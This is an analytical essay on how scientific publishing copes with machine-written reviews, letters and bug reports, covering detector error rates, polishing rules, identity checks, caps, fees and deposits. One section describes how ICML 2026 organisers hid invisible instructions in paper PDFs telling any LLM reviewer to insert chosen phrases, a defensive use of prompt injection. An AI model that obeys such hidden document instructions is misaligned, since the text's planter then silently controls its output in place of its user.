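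ICLR has tried to raise the penalty for extensive undisclosed LLM use by rejecting the papers involved. The JAMA Network has moved towards prohibition. RheumNow's *Updated Guidance for Artificial Intelligence Use in Medical Publications* (2026) summarises the rules the network issued in August 2026. They ban AI-drafted letters, online comments, opinion pieces and authors' responses to reviewers. Authors may use AI to check grammar without disclosing it, and to translate a manuscript if they disclose the software, its version, the dates and how they used it. The RheumNow article's author disclosed using AI to research and organise it, which gives readers a reason to be careful but doesn't identify the sentences they should check.

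The ban on drafting discourages honesty, because a letter writer who declares a machine-written draft is admitting to a breach. It also leaves honest critics unsure what is allowed. The statistician in Jakarta may ask an LLM to correct a letter's grammar but not to draft it, and many requests fall between the two. NISO's *JAMA Network Releases Updated AI Guidance for Authors* (2026) quotes a more useful part of the guidance, which makes authors responsible for accuracy "whether AI generated or assisted or produced solely by humans".

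### What a detector's flag is worth

A detector works without the writer's cooperation, but an editor needs to know how many flagged texts have a human author. In Gusev's tests, the detector MELD flagged 100% of generated reviews, 39.5% of human reviews that an LLM had polished, and at most 0.4% of the reviews that any source published before 2023. Suppose a conference receives 200 generated reviews, 300 polished ones and 500 that people wrote without help. MELD will flag about

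200 × 1.00 + 300 × 0.395 + 500 × 0.004 = 200 + 118.5 + 2 = 320.5.

About 120 of these roughly 320 reviews (38%) have a human author, and nearly all of those are polished reviews, which many conferences allow. As with flags on prolific letter writers, this percentage depends on how many reviews of each kind there are. If only 50 of the thousand reviews were generated and 450 were polished, MELD would flag about 230, and 78% of those would have a human author. Gusev therefore warns against using the flags to take action against an individual reviewer.

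Short texts are harder to classify. Li, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *MELD*, set a threshold meant to flag 1% of human texts. In a validation test, it flagged 1.6% of all human texts and 5.5% of those with 192 words or fewer. At 5.5%, a site that received 500 short comments from people who had used no AI would wrongly flag about 28. Li and colleagues recommend setting the threshold on human texts similar to those the detector will classify, so a journal could use its own letters from before 2022.

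A detector's score is also weak evidence of where the argument came from. *Does a Human-drafted Letter Edited by Chat Generative Pre-Trained Transformer Escape Detection* tested the letter about birth weight with five free detectors. All five gave the original a 0% probability of being AI-generated, and gave the same score to a version in which ChatGPT had corrected only serious errors. When ChatGPT was told simply to edit the letter, the scores rose to between 89% and 100%. The letter's author had thought of the objection before using ChatGPT, but this was a single letter, tested once.

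### Why polishing-only rules are hard to enforce

Many conferences and journals let reviewers polish their own text with an LLM but not use one to write the review. Saha, Juneja and colleagues (2026), in *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable*, tested whether detectors can distinguish these two uses. They had LLMs polish 3,499 human reviews from 2017 or earlier, expand the reviews' main points into new text, or review the same papers from scratch, and then ran five detectors on the results.

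The two commercial detectors were good at the extremes. Pangram labelled 98.3% of the fully generated reviews as AI and none of the human ones. But it also labelled 3.1% of the polished reviews as AI, and its competitor GPTZero labelled 3.4% of them that way. These are the results for the thousand reviews in the earlier example:

| Reviews | Flagged by MELD | Labelled AI by Pangram |
|---|---|---|
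| 200 generated | 200 | 197 |
| 300 polished | 118.5 | 9 |
| 500 unaided | 2 | 0 |
| Share of flags with a human author | 38% | 5% |

The two rates come from different tests, and Pangram has a separate "mixed" label for reviews that combine human and AI writing, so the comparison is rough. Pangram still looks much safer for this purpose. But NeurIPS 2025 had more than 75,000 reviews, and if reviewers had polished 30% of them with an LLM, Pangram would have wrongly labelled about 700 as AI. The risk to a reviewer also depends on which LLM they choose. Pangram labelled 0.5% of the reviews polished by GPT-5 as AI and 5.5% of those polished by a Qwen model, although using either would have followed the rule.

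Better detectors would not fully solve the problem, because polishing can change what a review says. Saha and colleagues found that LLMs asked only to polish a review sometimes added new content, especially when they were also given the paper or were not told to preserve the reviewer's points. A reviewer trying to obey the rule could therefore submit a criticism they had never thought of. When a reviewer instead supplied the main points and an LLM wrote them up, Pangram labelled more than 90% of the reviews as AI, although a person had done the judging.

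A complete ban on AI use is easier to enforce against generated reviews, because unaided reviewers would face almost no false accusations. But Pangram labelled about three-quarters of the polished reviews as human, so most polishing would go undetected. Reviewers who obeyed the ban would lose help with their English, while those who ignored it would usually keep it.

### Hidden phrases at ICML 2026

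ICML 2026 banned LLMs for some reviewers, and its organisers enforced the ban without a text detector. Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues (2026) describe the method in *On Violations of LLM Review Policies*. The organisers hid instructions in each paper's PDF, where human readers would not see them, telling any LLM to include two particular phrases in its review. They picked the phrases at random from a list of 170,000, which gives about 14 billion possible pairs, so a reviewer would almost never use both by chance. A person checked every match, for instance to make sure that the reviewer wasn't just reporting the hidden text. The organisers put the chance of even one false accusation at 1 in 10,000.

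The ICML organisers caught 506 reviewers who had agreed not to use an LLM but had used one for a total of 795 reviews. ICML had warned that reviewers who failed in their duties might have all their own papers rejected. The organisers rejected 497 papers whose authors had nominated one of these people to review as a condition of having the paper considered. They also deleted the 795 reviews, which left some area chairs looking for replacements. According to ICML's *Peer-review Ethics*, the conference may give the names of people who break its ethics rules to other conferences and journals that ask for them.

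The evidence against these reviewers was far stronger than a detector's score. It showed that they had given the paper to an LLM and used its output, but not that their criticisms were wrong. The organisers explicitly made no judgement about quality. The penalty also affected co-authors who had done nothing wrong.

Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge that the method catches only careless reviewers, because it is easy to get around once people know about it. It matched about 1.5% of the reviews written under the ban, although 22.5% of reviewers later admitted breaking the ban. In Kim and colleagues' data, Pangram classified as human-written only 59% of the reviews by people who had asked to work under the ban. Survey respondents who broke the rules often blamed their workload or said they were unsure what was allowed, and a penalty addresses neither problem.

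Journals could not easily copy this for letters. ICML's reviewers had accepted the ban in advance, worked from files the conference controlled, and often had papers of their own under review. A letter writer usually works from the published article, has agreed to nothing beforehand, and loses only the letter if the journal rejects it.

### Verifying the critic's identity

Journals can also check who is sending a criticism. The available checks establish different things:

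| Check | What it shows | What it costs honest critics | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| ORCID login | The submission comes from the holder of a particular ORCID account | A few minutes to register | Anyone can register, and users decide what their record contains |
| Institutional account | A university, hospital or company has given the person an account | Exclusion, if they are patients, retired or independent | People can lend accounts, and the institution has not read the letter |
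| Proof-of-personhood credential | The holder is a real person who has enrolled only once | An initial check, which some people can't or won't complete | Holders can lend or sell the credential, or submit machine-written text |

Proof-of-personhood credentials are the least familiar of these. An issuer checks once, perhaps in person or from an identity document, that somebody is a real person who has not enrolled before. The person receives a cryptographic key, which they can use to prove to a website, without giving their name, that they hold a credential. In some designs, the website sees a pseudonym that stays the same on that site but can't be matched to the person's pseudonyms elsewhere. A site like PubPeer could then tell whether ten anonymous comments came from ten people or from one, without learning who wrote them.

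Identity checks help against fake reviewers who impersonate real scientists, although an email address that resembles a university's may still fool a hurried editor. They help much less against mass-produced letters. The physician with 84 letters is a real person who signed them and would probably pass all three checks. Knowing the physician's identity mainly helps an editor connect the 84 letters to one another, and it makes it possible to cap submissions.

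### Signing reviews and publishing them

Journals can publish reviews without naming the reviewers, and the two practices have different effects. Publishing reviews lets outsiders compare them, as Oviedo-García did to trace the review mill, although publishers can also check confidential reviews. Kim and colleagues cite a survey of more than 2,000 machine learning researchers, who thought that open review policies could help deter AI-generated reviews. The survey recorded opinions and did not measure deterrence. ICLR publishes its reviews, but its reviewers now repeat one another more than they used to.

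The risk of embarrassment from signing a review does not always prevent misconduct. The review mill's members put their names to templates, and named reviewers at other journals still asked for citations to their own work. Signing can also put honest reviewers' careers at risk. A postdoc who finds a fatal flaw in a professor's paper may later apply for a job in that professor's department, and so may prefer to sign a mild review or decline to review. Publishing reviews without names avoids this problem and keeps most of the benefit, since anyone can still search the reviews for copied text.

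### Critics who need to stay anonymous

The same problem is more serious in post-publication review, where a critic may be accusing a supervisor or employer of an error. A doctoral student who correctly identifies an error in a table from the supervisor's best-known paper can lose a reference, a grant or a visa as a result. The people best placed to notice a problem often work close to its source, so requiring every critic to sign their name would silence some of the best-informed criticism.

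There are also strong reasons for critics to give their names. Anonymous critics lose nothing by being wrong, can hide a rivalry with the authors, and can pretend to be several people. If an author receives thirty anonymous complaints, nobody can tell whether they came from thirty readers or one.

Critics can be accountable to an editor and anonymous to everyone else. ICML's organisers could sanction 506 reviewers who were anonymous to authors, because the organisers knew their identities. A journal can do the same for letters by checking the writer's identity, asking about conflicts of interest and printing the letter without a name. The critic then has to trust the editor, which is difficult if the editor is a friend of the accused author. A lasting pseudonym avoids the need for that trust, because readers can see how often the critic's earlier comments were right, and the critic has a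 reputation to lose. It works less well for a whistleblower, who may have only one thing to report.

For most letters, it seems best to verify the writer privately and publish the name only with consent. Sites that limit comments to publicly verifiable information have less need to check the writer's identity, even privately. Requiring names there burdens critics who have something to fear, but not serial letter writers, who sign gladly because they want the credit.

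### Asking for a quotation

*Clinical Orthopaedics and Related Research* uses an AI detector to decide which writers to question. In 2023 its editor-in-chief, Seth Leopold, and the editors of three other journals warned in *Artificial Intelligence Applications and Scholarly Publication in Orthopaedic Surgery* that machine-written letters were extremely difficult to distinguish from human ones. By 2025 Leopold's journal had received more letters in six months than in any previous full year. When the detector flags a submission, the editors now ask the author for a verifiable quotation from each cited source that supports the claim it is cited for, *Science* reports.

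The rule tests the references, whatever tool produced them. The physician behind the malaria letter could not have met such a request, because Chaccour's paper had no supporting sentence to quote. A surgeon who had used an LLM to tidy a sound letter could copy out the sentences. A careless person would fail whether or not they had used an LLM.

This also makes the detector's mistakes much less harmful. If a journal rejects flagged letters, an honest writer who is wrongly flagged loses the letter. Under the quotation rule, the same writer loses perhaps 15 minutes, assuming five references at three minutes each. Someone who has not read the five sources has to open and search them, so the request takes the insincere writer longer than the sincere one, as a costly signal should. An LLM with access to the papers could reduce that difference by finding the quotations in seconds. But if the quotations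 are real and support the claims, the editor has still learned that the references are sound.

Leopold told *Science* that the rule makes more work for the journal's small staff. If each letter cites five sources and checking a quotation takes two minutes, the 21 flagged letters would take 3.5 hours. Applying the rule to all 43 writers would take about seven hours. The journal could drop the detector and treat everyone alike with about 3.5 more hours of work every six months.

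The rule has gaps. A writer can quote a sentence out of context, such as one describing a theory that the source goes on to reject, so an editor has to read the surrounding paragraph when the point is important. Some sources are behind paywalls or in languages the editor can't read. And a letter that complains about wide confidence intervals and cites nothing has no references to quote. For that kind of letter, an editor could ask the writer to quote the conclusion being disputed and anything the criticised paper already says about the limitation. The PRiMER letter would have had to quote the same limitations it presented as discoveries. Quotations are better evidence of having read the paper than a declaration is, because the editor can check them.

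### Does provenance matter once a claim can be checked?

Once a check has settled whether a claim is true, it no longer matters who made it. But most checks are less certain, and then the writer's record still counts. The odds that a claim is true after a check are

odds before the check × how many times likelier that result is if the claim is true.

Suppose an editor asks a colleague to check an objection, and the colleague confirms 95% of true objections and 5% of false ones. A confirmation multiplies the odds that the objection is true by 0.95 / 0.05 = 19. If the critic is usually right 60% of the time, the objection is now 97% likely to be true. If the critic is right only 10% of the time, it is 68% likely to be true, and a second check would be sensible before the journal asks for a correction. With a check that is right 99.9% of the time, the two figures become 99.9% and 99.1%, so the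 editor no longer needs to consider who wrote the objection.

Who or what wrote a criticism still matters when the criticism is testimony. A technician who reports that a colleague invented the measurements may have no calculation to show, and the published paper may look consistent. The editor or the institution has to know who the technician is, whether the technician worked in the laboratory at the time, and whether the technician has a reason to lie, though they can keep the name from the authors. An LLM could write a convincing account of the same events without anyone having witnessed them. Such testimony is often most useful for showing where to look, because a request for the original notebooks may produce evidence that other people can check.

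## Limiting and pricing criticism

An editor who knows who wrote every letter still has to read them all. Journals and websites therefore also try to reduce the number of criticisms they receive by closing a channel, capping how much each person may send, asking for an endorsement, making people wait or charging a fee.

Josh Dahl, who manages the submission system ScholarOne, reports that its journals received 33% more manuscripts in the first quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, compared with 17% growth the previous year. Journals that had been getting fewer than 15 submissions a quarter, which often rely on part-time editors, received 81% more. These figures cover manuscripts, not letters, and Dahl stresses that they can't be used to separate honest growth from low-effort AI-assisted papers. Editors have mostly responded by rejecting more manuscripts without peer review. Between 2022 and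 2025, these desk rejections rose 72%, while decisions of all kinds rose 43%.

### Limits that already exist

Journals restricted criticism before LLMs were widely used. *Post-publication critique at top-ranked journals across scientific disciplines* (Hardwicke, Thibault and colleagues, 2022) examined 330 leading journals in 22 disciplines and found that 37% accepted no post-publication critique. The others often limited its length and the time allowed for submitting it, with medians of 1,000 words and 12 weeks.

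Published critiques were rare even at the journals that accepted them. Of 2,066 randomly chosen articles from 2018, only 39 (1.9%) had one. Authors replied to 44 of the 58 critiques, and in 41 of those replies they maintained that their conclusions were unchanged. Far more than 1.9% of papers probably contain an error worth reporting, so most valid criticism was already going unpublished before anyone worried about receiving too much of it.

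Clinical medicine had the strictest limits, with medians of 400 words and four weeks, yet it published the most critiques. Tight limits may therefore affect what critics write more than how many of them write. Critics can rarely request the data and repeat the analysis within four weeks, but an LLM can write 400 words in a minute. A short deadline thus favours quick letters over careful reanalysis. The malaria letter, for example, arrived two days after the paper it criticised.

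### What a lost criticism is worth

A limit saves time on every letter it stops, including the correct ones. If each letter takes 110 minutes, as in the earlier example, a limit that stops 50 letters a year, 5 of them correct, saves about 18 hours for each correct letter lost. Whether the limit is worthwhile depends on how serious the errors reported in those five letters were.

Researchers disagree about whether deterring bad submissions is worth losing some good ones. In *ML Researchers Support Openness in Peer Review* (2025), a survey about conference papers, 45% of respondents said they would prioritize deterring extremely poor submissions. About 40% would rather keep more good submissions, even if more bad ones came with them.

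### Closing a channel

Refusing a whole type of text, as *Neurosurgical Review* did with letters, takes the least work. In October 2025, arXiv stopped accepting review articles and position papers in computer science unless a journal or conference had already peer reviewed and accepted them. According to 404 Media, arXiv complained that many were "little more than annotated bibliographies". But researchers also use position papers to argue that a field is going wrong. Someone who thinks a popular benchmark measures the wrong thing now has to get a position paper accepted by a journal or conference before posting it on arXiv.

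Elazar and Antoniak (2026), in *LLM-Generated or Human-Written?*, estimated whom the rule would affect, using the titles and abstracts of papers already on arXiv. In 2025, the detector Pangram flagged 43% of review and position papers in computer science, compared with 23% of other papers. So arXiv was right that the problem is worse among reviews. But there are far fewer reviews, and Elazar and Antoniak estimated that about 4,800 were flagged, compared with 26,800 other papers. The rule would have kept out only about 15% of the flagged papers, and more than half of the reviews it kept out would have been ones Pangram hadn't flagged.

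The loss also varies widely by field. Review and position papers made up 49% of papers in arXiv's Computers and Society category but 2.4% of those in Computer Vision.

These are forecasts of the rule's effect, since arXiv did not release data on the papers it rejects. They also probably overstate how many papers an LLM wrote in full, because Pangram flagged only 58% of the originally flagged papers when it checked their full text. Submissions have kept rising regardless. Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* reports that arXiv passed 30,000 submissions in a month for the first time in March 2026.

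Kuhle adds a longer-term objection about questions that AI gets wrong. Suppose some authors copy the AI's wrong answer, while careful authors reach the right one 90% of the time. If a server posts everything, the right answer stays in the majority as long as fewer than 44% of authors copy the AI. If peer reviewers accept only half of the papers that disagree with the AI, that limit falls to 26%. A server that requires peer review inherits whatever bias reviewers have against dissent.

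People sometimes close a channel for criticism because the criticism is right. Newsroom America carries a November 2026 report that the computer scientist Donald Knuth has temporarily stopped accepting error reports for his books, and that readers with LLMs can generate them faster than he can check them.

### What happened at curl

The best-documented case of this kind comes from software. The maintainers of curl, a free data-transfer program with billions of installations, ask the public to report security flaws. A report resembles a critical letter because somebody has to check whether the alleged fault in published work exists. Until early 2026, the project paid rewards for confirmed flaws.

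Stenberg (2026), in *High volume AI vulnerability reports*, describes a typical fake report from that period, in which the function said to be at fault did not exist and the crash never happened. On 1 February 2026, project leader Stenberg and the other maintainers ended the rewards. They also moved reporting from HackerOne, a website for security reports, to the code-sharing site GitHub.

The surge in reports seemed to stop. Only eight arrived on GitHub, according to Stenberg's weekly email of 27 February 2026, and one of them described a real vulnerability. But the maintainers returned to HackerOne within a month, still without offering rewards, and new reports came in as if people had been waiting for it to reopen. By 11 April, according to another of Stenberg's emails, reports were arriving at a little over twice the 2025 rate. On one day in May, 18 arrived, which Stenberg compared to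 two months' worth two years earlier.

The quality of the reports had changed. Stenberg (2026), in *ignore the slop*, wrote in October that invented reports had practically disappeared since the spring, although AI now had some part in every report. Ending the rewards may have driven away people gambling on a payout, or the models may have improved. Both happened within a few months, so we can't tell from curl's experience which mattered more.

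Assessing a report takes hours to days, according to Stenberg's slides, and good reports take longer than fake ones. About ten reports arrived each day in late October. Even at four hours each, they would have occupied five people full time.

In November, *curl on OSS-Scanner* (Stenberg, 2026) described 45 claimed vulnerabilities that curl received in a single email from an Anthropic scanning service it had asked to join. The maintainers confirmed five of them, about 11%. Most of the others were ordinary bugs, so the scanner had usually found a real fault but overstated its importance.

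The maintainers tried several other limits during the year. They closed the reporting form for a month in the summer and expected a backlog when it reopened, but Stenberg wrote in an email of 8 August that it never came. Seven reports arrived in the first week, and one was confirmed. The counts were the same in the week before the April email, and during the month on GitHub one in eight reports was confirmed. These numbers are very small, but they show no sign that moving or closing the channel stopped bad reports more effectively than good ones.

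Since 26 October, curl has asked people to report minor flaws in public and keeps only serious ones private (Stenberg, 2026, *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*). More than 90% of past submissions would count as minor. Stenberg doesn't expect each report to take less work, but hopes that more people will share the work. The drawback is that attackers get slightly longer to exploit minor flaws. The maintainers had considered dismissing minor flaws, but another organisation could then register them as vulnerabilities.

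It is too early to measure the effect, but a journal could copy the idea. Readers could post small corrections as public comments beneath a paper, and the editor would handle only criticisms that might change a conclusion.

### Caps per person

A cap lets people keep submitting but limits how much each person can submit. Since September 2025, the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) has accepted at most six grant applications a year from each principal investigator. One investigator had submitted more than 40 in a single round. The computer vision conference CVPR allowed each author to submit at most 25 papers in 2025. Nobody seems to have published a measurement of how either cap changed the quality of submissions.

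curl uses a cap for proposed changes to its code. Stenberg's email of 24 October says that each contributor may now have only two open at a time, whether or not they use AI. This cap limits unfinished work instead of a yearly total, so someone whose proposals are quick to check can send many over a year. A journal could similarly allow each writer one undecided letter. Stenberg gives no figures for the effect. *curl up 2026* (2026) also includes rate limits in a list of features that the project wants from a platform for security reports.

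A cap at a single journal would hardly affect the most prolific letter writers, because they spread their letters across many journals. A shared cap of six letters a year would have cut the physician's 84 letters by 93%. It would also have blocked half of the 12 sound letters the biostatistician writes each year. An editor could reduce that loss by exempting any letter that points to an error someone can check in a minute.

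Caps also encourage people to use several accounts or, as with Pandey's threshold, to take turns as corresponding author. A shared cap therefore needs reliable identity checks and has to apply to every named author.

### Endorsement by an established member

arXiv has long required newcomers to have an endorsement, but an email address at a university or research institute was usually enough to get one automatically. It ended this in mathematics in December 2025 and in other subjects in January 2026. Under the rules in *Math Endorsement*, a newcomer now needs both an institutional address and a claim to an earlier arXiv paper that a co-author submitted. Anyone else has to find an established author in the field to vouch for them. Endorsers check that a paper suits the subject, and arXiv doesn't expect them to verify it.

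The effect of this rule is the best measured of any in this section. Wang (2026), in *The Hidden Costs of Gatekeeping in Open Science*, compared the weekly numbers of first-time submitters in 143 subject categories before and after the change. Relative to all submissions, they fell by about 13%, and other versions of the analysis gave between 11% and 18%. The fall varied greatly between fields:

| Field | Change in first-time submitters | Average number of co-authors per researcher |
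|---|---|---|
| Quantitative biology | −49% | 14.1 |
| Economics | −49% | 2.8 |
| Computer science | −21% | 13.9 |
| Mathematics | −6% (could be chance) | 2.4 |
| Physics | −6% (could be chance) | 89.6 |

Wang argues that the rule hurts newcomers most in fields where researchers have few collaborators, because they struggle to find someone to endorse them. Physics and economics fit this explanation, but mathematics doesn't, because mathematicians have the fewest co-authors of all and the field lost few newcomers. The share of researchers who already post on arXiv may matter more. Nearly everyone in mathematics and physics does, so a newcomer's supervisor can usually endorse them.

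Some of the missing biologists may have gone to bioRxiv, a preprint server that did not change its rules. Wang reads the rise in its submissions, from 178 to 202 a day, as a sign that they did. But arXiv's quantitative biology section had lost fewer than two newcomers a day, so nearly all of the increase must have another cause. The rule did keep people out, but Wang did not measure the quality of the missing papers, so we don't know whether it kept out the right people.

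Some people find the barrier hard to overcome. In the *Open Letter* (2026), an independent researcher describes disclosing a disability and asking arXiv for an accommodation. arXiv replied that it could not make exceptions.

Endorsement would be an especially bad way to screen criticism. Endorsers are established members of the field, and many will be colleagues of the authors the critic wants to correct. A bookkeeper who notices that a table's percentages add up to 108 may know no one who can endorse the criticism. A group that mass-produces letters needs only one member to qualify, who can then vouch for the rest. Wang suggests that platforms use a rotating pool of editors instead of personal favours. This would be fairer, but the editors would have to spend the attention that endorsement was supposed to save.

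### Fees and waiting

Economics journals have long charged authors to submit papers. Fourie's *The Price of Submission* surveyed 500 leading economics journals in July 2026 and found that 113 charge a fee, with a median of $143. Of the 50 highest-ranked journals, 68% charge one, compared with 2% of the 50 lowest-ranked. Among the journals whose fees Fourie could compare with 2019, 23 had raised them and one had lowered them.

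Fourie also treats waiting as a price. A rejected paper can go to the next journal down, so what an author gains from trying the better journal is only the difference between the two. Leaving out the discounting of later rewards, an author should submit if

p × (V − C) − waiting cost ≥ fee,

where p is the chance of acceptance, V is the value of publishing in this journal, and C is the value of sending the paper straight to the next one. Suppose V is $2,000, C is $1,200 and p is 20%. The attempt is then worth $160, and the author will pay the median fee of $143. If waiting for a decision costs the author $50, the attempt is worth $110 and they won't. A slow journal can therefore discourage as many authors as a fast one while charging less. Cotton (2013), in *Submission Fees and Response Times in Academic Publishing*, had already treated fees and delays as two things that a journal sets together.

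A fee that shortens one journal's queue doesn't necessarily reduce the total amount of refereeing. If each rejection leads to another attempt with probability r, and there are five journals to try, the expected number of attempts is

1 + r + r² + r³ + r⁴.

This is 1.94 when r is one half and 5 when authors never give up. A fee reduces refereeing across the whole system only if authors stop submitting, try fewer journals or choose journals that use fewer reviews. Otherwise the paper goes to another journal, whose editor has to find referees. Fourie's survey can't show which of these happens, because it records prices and not how authors respond to them.

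A fee for letters at one journal would probably have a worse effect. Someone who only wants a publication could avoid the fee by criticizing a different paper in a journal that charges nothing. But a critic who has found an error in a particular paper has to write to the journal that published it, so the fee would deter them from sending a letter and leave them, at most, a comment on a site such as PubPeer.

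Making critics wait has a similar fault. A long queue hurts authors because they can submit a paper to only one journal at a time, but a serial letter writer loses little because they can write the next letter while the last one waits. The delay mostly harms readers who go on using an uncorrected paper. Nobody seems to have measured how waiting times affect critical letters.

To avoid burdening occasional authors, the AI conference IJCAI-ECAI 2026 charged $100 per paper but waived the fee if none of the authors had another paper under submission there. A journal could likewise make each writer's first letter of the year free, which would protect most people who write only when they have found something. However, people could avoid the fee by opening a new account for each letter.

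*AI and Publication Commons* proposes a more elaborate scheme. In its model, a journal that can observe AI use gets the best possible outcome by charging for submissions, charging extra for AI use and paying reviewers. When AI use is hidden, authors can opt for a separate track with AI-assisted review, and those who used AI choose to do so. The hidden case seems closer to reality because disclosure is so unreliable.

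### A deposit that honest critics get back

A refundable deposit is money that a writer pays on submission and loses only if the journal judges the submission unfounded. Suppose an opportunist values a publication at $50, has a 20% chance of getting one, and spends $1 on writing the letter. They expect to gain 0.2 × $50 − $1 = $9, so they send it. A careful critic gains nothing personally and writes because readers should know about an error. Suppose also that the journal judges 60% of the opportunist's letters unfounded, compared with 5% of the critic's.

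| | Opportunist | Careful critic |
|---|---|---|
| Expected gain with no charge | $9 | $0 |
| After a $10 fee | −$1 | −$10 |
| Average loss from a $50 deposit | $30 | $2.50 |
| Expected gain with the deposit | −$21 | −$2.50 |

The fee stops the opportunist by a dollar and costs the critic ten. The deposit puts the opportunist off far more strongly at a quarter of the cost to the critic. In fact, $50 is more than the journal needs. A deposit works when

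deposit × chance of losing it > expected gain from the letter,

so anything above $15 would deter this opportunist. At $15, the critic would lose 75 cents on average.

All of this depends on fair judging. If a hurried editor labels 40% of the critic's letters unfounded because they are hard to follow, even a $15 deposit costs the critic an average of $6 a letter. If the two writers were equally likely to lose their money, the deposit would deter both equally, as a fee does, and would be more work to administer.

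The journal also has to be able to afford the judging. If an expert paid $60 an hour needs an hour to rule on a letter, a forfeited $50 deposit doesn't cover the cost. Forfeited deposits can't fund the judging anyway, because a working system deters opportunists and so few deposits are forfeited. The journal has to fund it from the time it saves by receiving fewer letters.

The journal could keep a critic's deposit only when the critic cites a paper that does not exist or claims that the criticized paper omits something it plainly includes. An editor can check either in minutes, so the rule would take little work to enforce. A critic who made a reasonable argument and turned out to be wrong would get the money back.

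arXiv already applies a penalty of this sort without using money. CERN Courier (2026) reports that it suspends authors for a year when there is "incontrovertible evidence" that they did not check an LLM's output, such as references to papers that don't exist. After the suspension, some have to submit peer-reviewed work, typically three times, before the restriction ends. Authors in effect stake their right to post, which costs a careful author nothing however poor they are. There is no separate measurement of the effect. The number of submissions that arXiv holds back for closer inspection was still climbing in July 2026. The rule also catches only careless people, and there will be fewer of those to catch as models stop inventing references.

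### The precedent of paying to send email

No journal appears to take refundable deposits for letters, so the closest precedents are proposals to deter unsolicited email by placing a burden on senders. Dwork and Naor's *Pricing via Processing or Combatting Junk Mail* (1992) suggested that the sender's computer should solve a small puzzle for each message. A few seconds of computing wouldn't matter to someone writing to a friend, but would make it impractical to send a million advertisements. *Flooded Zones Part 1* (2026) describes the same idea in LOCKSS, a system for preserving digital publications. At each step of an exchange, the computer making a request must have done more work than the computer answering it.

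Laurie and Clayton (2004) replied in *"Proof-of-Work" Proves Not to Work* that spammers could solve the puzzles on other people's hijacked computers. A puzzle hard enough to stop them would also have stopped many legitimate senders. Journals would have the same problem if they asked critics to do more work, such as filling in a longer form or summarizing the paper. An LLM can fill in the form in seconds, while an honest critic who doesn't use one may need an hour.

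Loder, Van Alstyne and Wash (2006), in *An Economic Response to Unsolicited Communication*, proposed that unknown senders post a bond, which the recipient could keep if the message was unwelcome. Judging the message takes little extra effort, because the recipient reads it anyway. But a recipient can also keep the bond after reading a message they were glad to get. This problem is much worse with criticism, because the recipients are the authors being criticized, and few messages are less welcome than a correct account of their mistake. Someone else therefore has to decide whether the critic gets the bond back.

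Email users never adopted either scheme widely. Their providers instead sort messages with automatic filters, which place no burden on honest senders unless they misclassify a message.

### Who can pay, and who decides

A $50 deposit is a minor inconvenience for a professor in Boston, but it may be a week's food for a student in a poorer country, even if the journal is certain to return it. Fourie likewise argues that refunding a submission fee later doesn't help someone who lacks the money today. Of the 500 economics journals, 88 offer waivers to authors in low-income countries, so journals can evidently run such schemes. But a waiver removes the deterrent for everyone who qualifies, which would probably include many of Wiwanitkit's junior co-authors.

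Multiple accounts are less of a problem for deposits than for caps, because someone with ten accounts has to put down ten deposits. They become a problem again if the journal waives the deposit for newcomers. The journal could instead rely on something other than money that is hard to duplicate. For example, it could verify writers' identities and let each verified writer send one letter at a time without a deposit.

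The hardest problem is that the people who set these limits often benefit from receiving less criticism. A journal that prints a correct letter admits that its reviewers missed something, and the editor who rules on the letter may have accepted the paper. If the journal keeps the forfeited money, it also profits from ruling against the critic. It can instead give the money to charity and send disputed rulings to someone outside the journal. It can also publish how many critiques it received, rejected and judged unfounded each year, so that readers can notice if it stops printing them.

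## Making criticism cheaper to check

Caps, fees and deposits all stop some correct criticism along with the bad. Editors could instead let critics send as much as they like and reduce the time it takes to check each criticism. Outsiders can repeat a quick check, so this also gives editors less room to bury criticism that embarrasses them.

### A format for checkable criticism

An editor can ask every critic for four things:

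- the exact claim in dispute, quoted from the paper;
- its place in the paper;
- the evidence against it;
- what would settle the matter.

The complaint that "the confidence intervals are wide" supplies none of these. Suppose it concerns a study of a rare tumour in which 20 patients had a new operation and 20 had the standard one. In the format, the complaint might become:

| Part | Entry |
|---|---|
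| Claim | "The new operation improves five-year survival." |
| Place | Last sentence of the abstract |
| Evidence | 12 of 20 patients survived after the new operation and 8 of 20 after the standard one. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about −10 to +50 percentage points, so it includes no benefit. |
| What would settle it | An analysis that rules out no benefit. Without one, "improves" should become "may improve". |

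The editor can redo the calculation without knowing anything about tumours. The standard error is √(0.6 × 0.4 / 20 + 0.4 × 0.6 / 20) = 0.155, so the 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 times that, or about 30 percentage points, on either side of the observed difference of 20. The authors can answer by pointing to another analysis or by changing one word.

The format makes bad letters quicker to reject, because an invented quotation or a wrong calculation is easy to spot. It won't reduce the number of letters, but if screening each one takes 5 minutes instead of 20, an editor can screen a hundred in about 8 hours instead of 33.

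Some good objections don't fit the form, such as that a study asks the wrong question or ignores a rival explanation. Human reviewers raise these more often than LLMs do, so a strict form would lose some of the criticism that is hardest to replace. An editor can accept "the whole paper" as the place if the critic explains which conclusion would change. If a critic has found a real error but filled in the form badly, the editor should ask a question before rejecting the criticism.

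### How PubPeer judges a comment

PubPeer's rules apply the same idea in more detail. Commenters should identify the figure, table, quotation or equation they are discussing, and demonstrate their conclusion instead of just stating it. Commenters who allege serious plagiarism must show the two texts side by side with the matching passages marked. Those who suspect that a figure repeats part of an image should first check whether the experimental design offers an innocent explanation. Moderators usually reject the output of automatic image-analysis tools, because in their experience commenters almost never interpret it correctly.

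Other rules target complaints that would fit any paper. PubPeer warns that "appending a brain-dump to a random quotation is insufficient", and that comments asking for a different paper are very likely to fail. It expects people who ask for an explanation to show that they have tried to understand the relevant sections. It also discourages dramatic words such as "glaring" and "devastating".

On PubPeer, anonymous comments and those from new pseudonymous accounts appear only after moderation, which can take up to a week. When a comment implies misconduct, moderators ask whether they would be happy to defend it as true in a defamation case. They also reject comments that are obviously wrong or unclear, especially when these are part of a series, and may limit campaigns of general remarks posted under many papers. PubPeer acknowledges that what its moderators judge obviously wrong depends on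 what they happen to know.

These rules exclude some valuable criticism. A technician who saw a colleague invent measurements, for example, has no public evidence to cite. PubPeer accepts such reports only from signed accounts, considers them case by case, and says it is not particularly suitable for whistleblowers.

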